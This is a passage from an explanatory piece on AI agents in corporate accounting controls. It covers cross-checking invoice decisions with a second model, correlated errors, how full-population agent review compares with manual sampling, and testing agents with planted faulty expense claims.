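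COSO's methods of validation include having two models check each other and comparing a model with a fixed algorithm. If two models disagree about an invoice, the company sends it to a person. The benefit depends almost entirely on how often both models make the same mistake. Agents that use the same model have the same flaws, and models from different vendors may also make the same errors, for example if both read the same blurred scan or follow the same badly written policy.

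A low rate of disagreement does not show that the pair works. In the last row of the table, the models never disagree, but 2,000 decisions are wrong. To measure shared errors, a company has to run both models on invoices with known answers and count those that both get wrong. *NOMOS* found that a second model adds 74% to the time taken on average, but published error rates for pairs of models in working accounting controls are lacking.

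Such figures may take time to appear, as KPMG (2026) finds that most departments that run companies' Sarbanes-Oxley, internal control and internal audit work are still at an early stage with AI. The 2% error rate here is an assumption, so until these departments publish results, a company has to measure its own rate for each design.

### Checking every item or sampling a few

An imperfect agent may still be better than the control it replaces. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 expense claims are improper, and a manager checks 25 claims at random without making a mistake. The manager has a 22% chance of finding at least one improper claim. An agent that reads all 10,000 and catches 80% of the improper ones finds 80. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the proper claims, it sends 278 claims to a person, of which 80 (29%) are improper.

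The agent doesn't have to be very good to find more improper claims than the manager. If it caught only 1% of them, it would find one, while the manager would find 0.25 on average. The advantage disappears if the company already checks every item with a fixed rule, or if the flagged claims go to someone who approves them without reading them.

Reading more items reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors an agent makes consistently. Suppose an agent misstates 2% of 10,000 amounts by $100 each. If the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the 200 errors mostly cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about $1,400. If the agent makes the same mistake each time, such as leaving out a discount, the total is wrong by $20,000. Similarly, if 30 of 100 improper claims are of a kind the agent never recognises, it will miss all 30 however many other claims it reads.

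A manager with a sample of 25 would probably also miss those 30, since the chance of drawing at least one is about 7%. But a manager who noticed one altered hotel receipt could go back and look for others.

A company learns more about what the agent misses by planting claims with known faults than by sampling the claims it approved. If the agent missed 20 improper claims among the 9,722 it approved, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them 95% of the time. If it catches 40 of 50 planted claims, it probably catches about 80% of claims with those faults. The planted claims need to include new kinds of fault from time to time, preferably chosen by someone who did not write the agent's instructions, because whoever wrote them may have overlooked the same cases as the agent.
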